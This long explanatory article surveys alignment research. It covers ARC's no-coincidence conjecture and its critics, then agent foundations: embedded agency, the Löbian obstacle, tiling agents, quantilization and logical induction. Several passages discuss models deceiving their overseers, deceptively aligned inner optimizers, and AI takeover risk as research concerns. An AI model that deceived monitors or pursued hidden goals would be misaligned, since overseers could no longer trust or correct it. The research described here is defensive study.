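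If V had to reject every circuit that lacks property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that every puzzle with no solution has a short proof that it has none. The connection comes from turning any ordinary circuit D, which reads n bits and outputs one, into a reversible circuit. The new circuit reads three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves x and y alone, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) = 1, so the new circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. A V that never erred could therefore certify, for any such D, that D never outputs 1.

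ARC also thinks NP and coNP are different, but it considers a 99 percent requirement much weaker than a 100 percent one. V only has to detect something that a random circuit would almost never have and that might lead to property P, without determining whether the circuit has P. For instance, V could accept any circuit with unusual proportions of gate types.

ARC took several attempts to choose the circuits and the property. It first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but V could check this by trying a few inputs, without an explanation. Many natural kinds of random circuit also give the same output on nearly every input, so always outputting 1 wouldn't be surprising. Neyman says ARC would revise the statement again if someone found another such trick.

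### Evidence about the conjecture

Before settling on circuits, ARC proved the principle in a simpler setting. According to the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, this was a network of three groups of n points, where each possible link between different groups is present with probability about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, such a network has about a million triangles on average, give or take a few thousand. Ten million would be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC proved that any excess somewhat beyond that size has a short explanation that V can check in time proportional to the number of links. Two other researchers extended the result to larger polygons and to permanents. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple for the principle to be interesting.

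There is little direct evidence for circuits. Neyman reports that ARC looked at small random circuits with property P and found the reason immediately obvious in each case. He admits that the belief that the same holds for large circuits rests mostly on the same intuition as Gowers's.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, tried to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks. They needed random networks that behave like random functions, which many don't. Two different inputs each produce a total at a neuron, and these totals are correlated over the random choice of weights. In a very wide network, the correlation at one layer depends only on the correlation at the previous layer and the activation function. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.61 in the next layer and keeps rising toward 1, so a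 deep network gives nearly the same output for every input. The correlation rises because ReLU's output is never negative, which gives every input the same positive average. Subtracting that average, about 0.4, makes the correlation fall from 0.5 to about 0.43 and then toward zero. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson prove that correlations shrink toward zero exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its average over a bell curve is zero.

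Dunbar and Aaronson's version of the conjecture uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function that meets this condition. The network has n inputs and n outputs, and the property is that no input of +1s and −1s makes every output negative. The conjecture seems to need a repair as stated, because the property is too common. There are 2^n such inputs, each with a 1 in 2^n chance of an all-negative output, so on average one input should have one. If the outputs were independent, about 37 percent of random networks would have the property by chance, which is too many for 99 percent of networks to have no acceptable explanation. Considering only half of the outputs would make the property rare. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They also note that their networks' outputs are further from independent than those of random reversible circuits, except perhaps when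 the networks are exponentially wide.

Another follow-up, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, shows that under an extra assumption about translating one hard problem into another, the conjecture would imply a version of itself with 99 percent replaced by any figure below 100 percent. V might need exponentially more time as the figure rose. The post's author leans toward thinking the original conjecture is false. Hilton found the stronger version plausible too, so the result didn't lower his confidence in the original.

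A commenter on ARC's post raised a more general objection. Logicians have shown that some short, true statements have only extremely long proofs, and the commenter argued that any formal system of heuristic arguments must have the same problem. On this view, most mathematical truths are arbitrary, like the fact that a particular program halts after exactly 100 steps, and have no explanation beyond a direct check. Hilton answered that arbitrary facts are a problem only if there are too many of them. Ten bits can specify any one of about 1,000 cases, and an event with a 1 percent chance should occur in about 10 of them by coincidence. The principle applies only when coincidences are much more common than chance would predict. ARC chose property P so that no coincidences would be expected.

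This answers the objection about halting programs, but not the one about formal systems, since a true and very surprising fact might still have no explanation that V can read. ARC acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. *refuting NCP*, a set of informal notes, suggests that the principle should hold for "squishy" (roughly, compressible) systems but not in general. That might be enough for ARC, which needs to explain trained networks, not every circuit.

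Nobody is likely to settle the conjecture soon. It is true if NP = coNP, so a disproof would show that NP and coNP differ. That would imply that P and NP differ, settling the most famous open problem in the field. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) suspects that a proof is impossible, because standard mathematics probably can't rule out the unlikely case that some enormous circuit has property P by luck. Researchers could still find a V that appears to work, or a family of circuits that appears to defeat every V. ARC staff say that learning the conjecture was false might lead them to change direction.

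### A former insider's doubts

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its agenda. He finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but not absurd. He calls the prospect of a formal language for all the heuristic arguments in mathematics frightening. Mathematicians have long used such arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them like the one for proofs. Doing so would revolutionize mathematics, and he thought ARC had not got very far.

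He also had a possible counterexample. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, such as

+ + + +
+ − + −
+ + − −
+ − − +

The Hadamard conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of 4. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this, but Matolcsi and his colleagues looked for a simple argument for it and couldn't find one.

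The presumption of independence makes the problem worse, because it points the wrong way. There are 2^400 ways to fill a 20-by-20 grid. Two random rows of 20 agree in exactly half of their positions about 17.6 percent of the time, and there are 190 pairs of rows. Treating the pairs as independent gives

2^400 × 0.176^190 ≈ 10^(−23)

as the expected number of Hadamard matrices of size 20. The estimate gets worse at larger sizes. In fact, such matrices exist at size 20, and an algebraic recipe based on the prime number 19 explains why. Similar recipes cover many other sizes, but no known recipe covers them all. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed, which he thought was an awkward foundation for a plan to make AI safe.

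The example doesn't directly apply to the circuit version. For any one size, a Hadamard matrix is itself a short reason that a program can check, but no single reason is known for all sizes. However, ARC's belief is broader than its conjecture, and Matolcsi objects to the belief. He had similar doubts about a few proven results, whose simplest explanations seemed to him less simple than the results themselves.

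In reply, an ARC researcher said the best case for the agenda rested on a more limited goal, a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He agreed that even this goal was daunting. It is also less than the general matching sampling principle requires, since the principle isn't limited to neural networks.

### Searching while the network trains

In an older post, Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano said he had no simple argument for why explanations should be feasible to find. But he thought a formal definition of an explanation would turn the task into a search with a clear score, which gradient descent might be able to do. If explanations were never larger than the models they explained, a program could search for both at once with a similar amount of compute.

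Christiano then gave a counterexample to that hope. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on and off by rules that fit in about 200 bits. From a random start, small patterns called gliders sometimes form and travel across the grid, which makes distant cells correlated. Explaining a correlation may require describing some pattern of 250 cells, which takes more bits than the rules do. But a pattern affects the averages only if it turns up fairly often, so a program that spends as much time looking at random cells as the simulation spends running them should find the pattern too. Christiano proposed that finding an explanation takes at most about as much computation as finding the model and running it. He had no proof of this and no clear counterexample.

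ARC later made the proposal exact in the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the random choices made along the way. For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation E(s), with

Time(E) ≤ O(Time(T))

The estimator G then has to match sampling as before, but on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

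One commenter on Christiano's announcement said that this sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the two aren't related. If finding good weights requires solving a hard puzzle, T has to solve it, and E has access to the steps T takes, so E never needs to solve a puzzle that T didn't.

Watching T also gives E information that it could never prove. Suppose T draws a million random networks and keeps the one with the highest average output. That network may have won by chance, without any unusual structure. E can record in π that T selected the network this way, but G has to accept the record without verifying it. ARC accepts this because the principle already requires G to be accurate on average over seeds. The alternative, giving G enough extra time to do without the record, would multiply its running time by the number of weights, which is impractical for a large model.

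### Why finished weights may be unreadable

Cryptography gives ARC another reason to watch training. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power can tell their scrambled versions apart. A neural network is a program, so somebody could in principle scramble one this way, and Winer of ARC points out that analyzing the finished weights would then be hopeless.

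This is compatible with the no-coincidence conjecture. If someone takes the circuit that flips every bit and scrambles it until it looks random, the scrambled circuit still has property P. There is also still a short π, consisting of the original circuit and the random choices the scrambler made, which V can check by repeating the scrambling and comparing the results. But someone who has only the scrambled circuit may have no feasible way to find that π.

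Ordinary networks may be far more readable than this, because gradient descent doesn't scramble them. ARC doesn't want to rely on that, because its estimates are supposed to hold up even if the model is trying to deceive people. In Winer's rough picture, each time the network learns something, E adds the same thing to π. If a model's plan relied on a fact of chemistry that no human knew, the estimator would take that fact into account too, and its estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise.

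The approach has a practical drawback, because companies often build new products by further training a model they already have. Matolcsi asked what would happen if ARC finished its method and a company then said its base model dated from 2024. As he understood it, ARC thought this could be fatal and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Explanations as compressions

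What E should write down is still unsettled, but Winer's best guess is a kind of compressed description. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while the results of a million fair coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than a million bits, even though there is nothing to understand about them except that they are random.

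A second measure, sophistication, tries to count only the part worth understanding. For a million flips of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the shortest program that outputs the results is typically about 469,000 bits long, but nearly all of it lists which flips came up tails. Giving the number of heads takes only about 20 bits, and the results are a typical member of the set of sequences with that many heads. Sophistication is the length of the short part of the program that describes this set.

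For a network, the short part would describe a distribution from which the trained weights are a typical draw. The estimator would then need to work on an average case instead of a worst case, and ARC's successes have been on average cases.

Running time also matters. AlphaZero, a game-playing network from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games and the training algorithm, together with the random seed, would reproduce it exactly. But that program is a poor explanation, because using it would require repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests that good advice might be a series of programs that starts with the shortest, with each later program longer and faster than the one before. If so, π would look much like a record of how the network came about, as with the scrambled circuit. Winer says that ARC doesn't fully understand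 this connection.

He says these thoughts are half-baked because ARC doesn't "have a single non-trivial problem of this type" that it fully understands. He writes that finding good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be a huge red flag. Christiano also acknowledges, in the discussion under his announcement, that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks as exhaustively as it wants to.

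### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi's main objection to the search concerned how it would allocate its compute. When he was at ARC, the plan was to give the search a fixed amount of compute, some percentage of what training used, and a score that rewarded it for explaining important things. He thought nobody knew how to write such a score. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not a theory connecting the two. Deriving both from gravity gives a better explanation by most standards. But if the score rewards that, the search may use up its compute deriving Newton's physics, which the model never learned, before it reaches anything to do with deception. If the score lets too many facts stand unexplained, the search could leave "the model behaves nicely when asked" as one of them. Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation and considered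 it crucial for explaining anything interesting.

ARC had considered working backward from a catastrophe detector, looking only for an explanation of why it so rarely fires. This would focus the search on the parts of the model that affect how often the detector fires. Matolcsi wrote that ARC had no actual plan for tracing the signal back from the detector into the model.

Matolcsi also rejected an analogy with ordinary training. According to the analogy, gradient descent works without anyone specifying which facts to memorize and which to derive from others, so a search for explanations might work too. He answered that gradient descent succeeds by favoring simple ways to predict the data. A search for explanations would need to favor exposing a scheming model's reasons, even when doing so made nothing simpler and did not affect performance.

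Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer needs capacity allocation to explain a network's own calculations. ARC used to imagine one estimator, G(X | π), but now imagines a family of them, G_m(X | π), where m is the amount of computation the estimator may use. If X is a random quantity, such as the average output of a random network, the advice π can be empty and the estimate should improve as m grows. If X concerns a trained network with a trillion weights, there should be a single π of about a trillion numbers that helps with typical questions about that network. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out might need another n bits of advice.

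On this plan, π describes all the structure that training put into the network, so nobody has to choose what it should explain. π leaves out the many small details that have no reason behind them, and the estimator G works out as many of those as its running time allows. For the earlier circuit that depends on only 10 of its 100 input bits, π records which bits matter and G checks their patterns.

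This does answer the example of the apples and the Moon, because E would record what training built and would get no credit for physics that the model lacks. But it removes the choice of what to model by committing the agenda to explaining everything the network has learned. Christiano grants that this makes the agenda look much more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. The answer also depends on the same two bets, that a π of the right size exists and that E can build it in time. Christiano concedes, too, that someone must still choose what to model for empirical regularities, the facts about the outside world that the network has picked up from its data.

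### What the people involved expect

Matolcsi gave ARC's ambitious agenda about a 0 percent chance of working. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but explained that with so much at stake, he would have stayed at ARC if he had thought the chance was any higher. His estimate is therefore partly a refusal to act on very small probabilities. He did think the research had a decent chance of producing some useful technique along the way. He said his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance.

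Christiano's estimate of about 10 percent is at the lower end of that range, but its conditions for success are stricter than those Matolcsi reported for the other estimates. *Returning to ARC* defines success as meeting three conditions before broadly superhuman AI makes ARC's work obsolete. ARC must be able to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, its methods must work for models trained on real-world data, and the resulting estimates must be as good as ARC is aiming for, including on questions that sampling can't answer. His "less than 50-50" applies to the narrower claim that explaining a phenomenon is not too much harder than finding it. The gap between the two numbers leaves room for ARC to be right about that claim and still fail to develop the methods, handle real data, or finish in time. Including smaller benefits, he expects the next few years of ARC's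 work to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent.

Matolcsi also said what would change his mind. If ARC explained networks that perform one simple task, he would want to see the details before becoming much more hopeful. He would be extremely impressed by a single method that could explain several networks trained on different tasks. He wrote this in early 2025, before ARC had most of its results on random networks. Those results don't meet his test because the networks were untrained.

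## What would a theory of agency have to explain?

ARC wants to predict what particular networks do, while agent foundations researchers want to know what it means for any system to choose well. Theorists have an exact answer for one case, an agent that has unlimited computing power and is not part of the world it acts on. The open problems appear when they drop those two conditions.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

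Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known model of such an agent. At each step it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every program q that could be producing its observations and gives each a weight of 2^(−length of q in bits). It drops the programs that contradict what it has seen. With one step left to play, it picks the action a with the highest value of

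the sum, over every remaining program q, of 2^(−length of q) × (the reward q gives for a)

Suppose only two programs remain, of 10 and 13 bits, so the first has eight times the weight of the second. In the first, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0; in the second, the left gives 0 and the right gives 10. The left lever's weighted reward is 8 × 1 = 8 and the right lever's is 1 × 10 = 10, so AIXI pulls the right lever. With more steps left, it would also count the value of what it might learn.

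For any prediction method that fits in a 100-bit program, AIXI's total log loss exceeds that method's by at most 100 bits, however many observations they predict.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists this model's assumptions. The agent affects the world only through fixed channels, it can represent every possible world, it never has to reason about itself, and it isn't made of parts that could change or break. A robot or a program on a server has none of these advantages. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI succeeds by being much bigger than its world. They don't object that it is impossible to run, and would welcome another theory that was equally impossible to run.

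The guarantees fail even for two AIXIs in the same world. AIXI considers only environments that a program can at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself can't be approximated that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an AIXI that meets another AIXI is therefore in an environment it never considered, so theorems that assume the true environment is among those it considers don't apply.

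One obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that researchers usually assumed this would fail but hadn't proved it, and reports both positive and negative results.

Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four problems: how an embedded agent makes decisions, models the world, trusts its successors, and keeps its own parts from working against it.

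### Decisions

The usual way to make a decision is to work out what each action would lead to and choose the one with the best outcome. An embedded agent is part of the world, so its choice is a fact about the world, and only one of the actions will happen. A theory of decisions would have to define what would happen if the agent took an action it isn't going to take, even when the agent can prove that it won't.

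In ordinary probability, the probability of an outcome given an action is the probability that both happen divided by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain that it won't take the action, this is 0/0, so the probability of the outcome given that action is undefined.

Logic can give a worse result, as the five-and-ten problem shows. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the code of its world, and it spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

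"if I take $5 I get x, and if I take $10 I get y"

If the agent finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though it seems that it should never find one, since $10 is more than $5.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let P be any sentence. Löb's theorem is that

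if T proves "if P is provable, then P is true," then T proves P

As an article in Inference explains, T can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the sentences P that T can already prove. This is surprising because anyone who trusts T believes the statement for every P.

The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P." Suppose L has a proof. T can check that proof and so can prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives P. So T can show that if L is provable, P is provable. By assumption, T can also show that if P is provable, then P is true. Together these give "if L is provable, then P," which is L. So T has proved L, and P follows.

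Now let P be the sentence "if I take $5 I get $5, and if I take $10 I get $0."

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof in which $5 looks better, and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" sentence whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
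4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's code and the world's code are known, so T can prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, T proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, although *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets out the argument line by line and raises doubts about it. The third step, which looks the most suspicious, relies only on the standard meaning of "if" in logic. One might also worry that Löb's theorem ignores the limits on time and memory that a real agent has, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version that applies to reasoners with limited resources.

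Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the code treats the two bills differently. An agent that acted on the first proof it found about both bills would take the $10, since the straightforward proof is very short. But if the world runs on a more complicated program that does the same thing, the straightforward proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly does, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

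Other repairs have their own problems. Making the agent slightly unsure of its own actions avoids dividing by zero, but the agent may then imagine the wrong alternative. An agent that nearly always turns left might reason that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that turning right would therefore go badly. Forcing the agent to occasionally try each action at random lets it learn from experience, but an action can have different results when it is a habit than when it is a rare experiment. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an applicant wants to work as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing.

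*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes another repair. As one reader understood it, the agent reasons about its options without using its own source code as an assumption, so the fourth step fails. The reader pointed out that this solves the problem by restoring the barrier between the agent and the rest of the world.

A theory of decisions would also have to account for things the agent might have seen but didn't. Suppose Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. So before drawing,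 Alice should commit to hiding even a low card, although if she draws one, she will wish she could show it.

Updateless decision theory handles this game by having an agent do whatever its earlier self would have committed to. But the earlier self must foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

### Models of a bigger world

Standard Bayesian reasoning begins with a list of possible worlds and rules them out as evidence arrives. Most of its guarantees assume that the true world is on the list. An embedded agent can't count on this, because an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent.

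An agent's beliefs may never settle if every hypothesis it considers is wrong. Suppose someone keeps tossing a fair coin, but the agent considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: that it lands heads one third of the time or two thirds of the time. Each head doubles the odds in favor of two thirds, and each tail halves them. Whenever heads are ahead by 10, the agent is more than 99.9 percent sure that the coin favors heads. With a fair coin, heads will eventually be ahead by 10, then tails, then heads again, so the agent will keep switching forever between near certainty in one false hypothesis and near certainty in the other.

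Mathematical facts cause a similar problem. An ideal Bayesian knows every consequence of its beliefs, so one that knows the definition of π already knows its trillionth digit. Real reasoners have to be uncertain about such facts until they calculate them, which is called logical uncertainty. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. So every hypothesis available to a computable reasoner is wrong somewhere, and if the reasoner simply updates on each new proof, its beliefs can swing wildly.

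A theory of world models would have to define good reasoning for an agent in this position. One traditional test is that the agent should never accept a set of bets that it is certain to lose money on overall. No agent with limited time can pass this test, because someone who has worked out different consequences of the same axioms can exploit it. The definition therefore has to specify which bets count, and logical induction was an early answer. The theory would also have to explain how models at different levels of detail fit together. For example, if an AI's goal concerns people but its model of physics describes only particles, the theory has to explain how to connect the two and keep the goal intact when the model of physics changes.

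### Trust in successors

An agent that can improve itself, or build something more capable, needs a reason to believe that the result will pursue the same goals. It can't get this by predicting what its successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need a more capable successor. Demski and Garrabrant compare trusting such a successor to planning the route to a new city without planning each step. They add that for an embedded agent, building a successor and remaining the same agent over time are nearly the same problem, since its future self is another part of the world. A theory of agency would have to define when an agent is justified in trusting a successor whose actions it can't predict.

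Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff tried the simplest definition, which is proof. They called an agent "tiling" if it would approve building agents very like itself, which could then do the same. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky's announcement of their draft, credits a November 2012 workshop, whose participants included Christiano, with substantially refining the work.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which would follow the same rule and use the same system.

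1. A doesn't know what B will do, so it needs to prove that any action B takes will be safe.
2. B acts only when T proves "this action is safe." So A needs to prove, for each action b that B might take, "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe."
3. A has to prove this in T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for those actions that T can already prove safe.
4. So A would have to find a safety proof for every action B might ever take, including ones that depend on things B hasn't learned yet. That leaves nothing to delegate.

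This is the Löbian obstacle. It doesn't help to add a general rule to T that whatever T proves is true. If the enlarged system could apply the rule to its own proofs, it could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1," and by Löb's theorem it would then prove that 0 = 1.

An agent can safely assume that everything a weaker system proves is true. Let T₁ be a formal system T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. But people usually want a successor to be better, and here each one is a weaker reasoner than the last, until the process stops after 100 successors.

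Relaxing the demand for proof too far causes the opposite problem. An agent might have to press a button once, on any day it likes, and simply trust its future self. Each day it puts off the job because it trusts that tomorrow's agent will make sure it gets done, so it never presses the button. Demski and Garrabrant call this the procrastination paradox, and say that a successful theory has to avoid both this and the Löbian obstacle.

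The obstacle may have more to do with proof than with trust. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches some first results in that direction.

Trust of this kind also assumes that the first agent can state its goal. People usually can't, so they give an AI a measurable stand-in, and optimizing a stand-in tends to make it a worse measure of what they wanted. One proposed safeguard, quantilization, has people specify a range of ordinary actions, and the AI picks at random from the fraction f of them that scores best on the stand-in. If the stand-in overestimates the true value by at most c on average over the whole range, it overestimates by at most c/f on average over the AI's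 picks. With c = 0.1, this limit is 0.2 when the AI picks from the top half and 10 when it picks from the top 1 percent. Even if people could supply the range and the value of c, Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for such an AI to build successors that limit their optimization in the same way.

### Parts with goals of their own

An agent can also create a threat inside itself. If it doesn't know how to solve a problem, it may search a large space of programs for one that works, and the program it finds may be a capable optimizer with a different goal. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced people who use contraception. This kind of mismatch is dangerous when the optimizer is deceptively aligned.

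Demski and Garrabrant use a simple problem to show why testing can't rule this out. Suppose you want a program that only ever outputs 1, and an output of 0 would be a catastrophe. You can run programs but can't understand their code. To be sure that a program is safe, you would have to run it for longer than any program of the same length can run before first outputting 0. That time is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A related function gives the most steps a Turing machine can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. The maximum is 107 steps for a four-state machine, but a five-state machine can take 47,176,870. Averaging over all programs of the same length, instead of considering the worst one, doesn't solve the problem.

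ARC draws a similar conclusion from the limits of testing, and tries to read the weights. Agent foundations researchers aim to find a way of solving problems that doesn't produce hostile optimizers in the first place. They would have to define an optimizer and what it means for part of a system to have its own goal. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that "optimization" is ambiguous, and settle for applying the term to any algorithm that people can naturally interpret as doing a lot of work to find something that scores highly.

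### Would anyone recognize a solution?

The negative results are ordinary mathematics, and anyone with the code can check that the agent takes the $5. It is much less clear what would count as a solution. Any programmer can write a program that takes the $10, but researchers want a general rule, and they disagree about the right answers in some test cases. For example, they disagree about whether an agent playing a game against an exact copy of itself should act as if it controlled both players.

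There may be no right answer. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes down a decision problem has already done most of the work by separating the agent from the rest of the world. They wonder whether people are fooling themselves about "correct" alternatives, but reply that intelligent agents in the real world do make decisions, and nobody can say how.

The Löbian obstacle is closer to a well-posed problem. Once someone has chosen a formal system and a rule for acting, whether an agent with that rule would approve a copy of itself is a precise question. But a positive answer would be useful only if the rule captured the kind of trust people need, and no theorem can show that. A theory of agency mostly needs definitions, and exact results rule out some of the candidates. ARC's program also has an undefined central term, "mechanistic," but ARC can still measure a method's error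 and running time.

Defenders of the field accept this description and say that the field's task is to find the definitions. Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein set out many of the same problems in the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014). Demski and Garrabrant describe that agenda as a list of things that would be valuable to understand for alignment, but they prefer to call the problems pieces of one puzzle. They fear that developers will build powerful optimizers while still confused about what an optimizer is, not that future AI systems will leave $10 bills on the table.

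In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth gives a more specific account of what a good definition does. Suppose engineers want to ensure that a device's radio noise reveals nothing about its secrets, and they check that the noise has zero correlation with the secret signal. If the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the noise is its square, the correlation is zero, but anyone who detects a 0 knows the secret. Zero mutual information, a stricter condition from information theory, would guarantee that no eavesdropper, however clever, could learn anything about the secret from the noise. Wentworth wants definitions of goals, optimizers and human values that hold up equally well when a powerful AI optimizes against them. These concepts may have no such definitions, just as "crab" probably has no exact definition.

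Alex Altair, who works in the field, explained its method on LessWrong in August 2025. He says that he studies something real by mathematical means without yet knowing which mathematical objects describe it. His work therefore differs from both science, where researchers look for theories that fit their observations, and mathematics, where they derive theorems from axioms. He finds it hard to see how experiments would help. He thinks researchers already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation, but don't understand what follows from them. He takes Turing as his model and doubts that Turing needed experiments for his 1936 paper.

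In the longest reply, an anonymous commenter argued that mathematics without experiments can be consistent and still describe nothing. Researchers can test their theories on humans and cheap AI models, and if a theory of agency doesn't apply to either, the commenter saw no reason to expect it to apply to the first dangerous AI. The commenter also suspected that computation is unusual in having such a neat definition, and that people remember Turing because most attempts of this kind are forgotten. Someone else answered that relativity and information theory also began with conceptual work, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The first commenter replied that those theories succeeded because people went on to test them.

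The complaint is old. In a 2013 strategy conversation with MIRI's leaders (MIRI, 2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that he often found himself calling the institute's choices bad strategy and that he didn't really know what its researchers were doing or why.

Defenders have tests for success, but they don't agree on them. Wentworth's "acid test" is to show, mathematically and empirically, that whatever meets a definition also has the other properties people expect. If Altair is right that current AI models don't display the thing he studies, nobody can yet do the empirical half. Turing's case suggests another test. He defined a mechanical procedure to answer an exact question that logicians had already posed. Alonzo Church had also answered it, using a definition that looked completely different, and Turing showed that the two were equivalent. If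 several groups independently arrived at equivalent definitions of an agent, that would be good evidence of success even without experiments.

A 2026 post, *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, accuses some researchers of building "castles in the sky" by piling theories on unstated assumptions. One defender replied that nobody can run experiments on a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Another commenter thought that today's systems still give useful information about what kind of superintelligence will exist. A third, who had lectured on agent foundations, asked why nobody had checked whether ChatGPT uses logical induction or whether Claude's weights contain natural abstractions. A theory meant for every agent should explain something about these systems, and this commenter thought that finding out why it didn't would be just as interesting.

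## What has been proved about idealized agents, and is any of it the same problem?

Logical induction and natural abstractions, the two theories this commenter wanted to see tested, are among the main positive results in agent foundations. Anyone can check the theorems behind these and the other results below, but it is harder to judge how closely the theorems' assumptions match the situation of a real AI system.

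### Reasoning as a stock market

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a stock market to define good reasoning about mathematical facts that nobody has proved yet. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices, and a price of 30 cents means it gives the sentence a 30 percent chance of being true. Each day a theorem prover adds newly proved sentences to a public list, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell.

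A trader is a program that works out its orders for day n in time polynomial in n. It exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Here "possible" covers every way the remaining sentences could turn out, given what is on the list. A reasoner is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which is that no trader exploits the market.

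Traders don't need to know any mathematics to profit from bad prices. If a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of collecting $1. A logical inductor can't keep offering such prices. It also can't swing forever between two opinions, as the Bayesian with two false theories of a coin did. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high, and make at least 20 cents on every swing, so every price must eventually settle down.

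Garrabrant and colleagues prove many other consequences in this way, by describing a trader who would get rich if the consequence didn't hold. If a program can quickly list theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the theorem prover takes to prove it. If no fast program can predict the digits of π better than chance, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents.

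The market still works when a sentence refers to its own price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on day n is below 80 cents. Traders want to buy it at any lower price and sell it at any higher one. The price approaches 80 cents, and gets so close that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

A logical inductor also trusts its future opinions. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a sentence a probability above 95 percent, it now gives that sentence at least 95 percent. The theorem makes an exception for sentences like the one about its own price, where the later opinion would make the sentence false. The Löbian obstacle prevents agents that rely on proof from having this kind of confidence in a later self. But the theorem is about beliefs, and a logical inductor doesn't make decisions. The 2025 paper by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport has only first results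 on whether an agent should trust what a successor will do.

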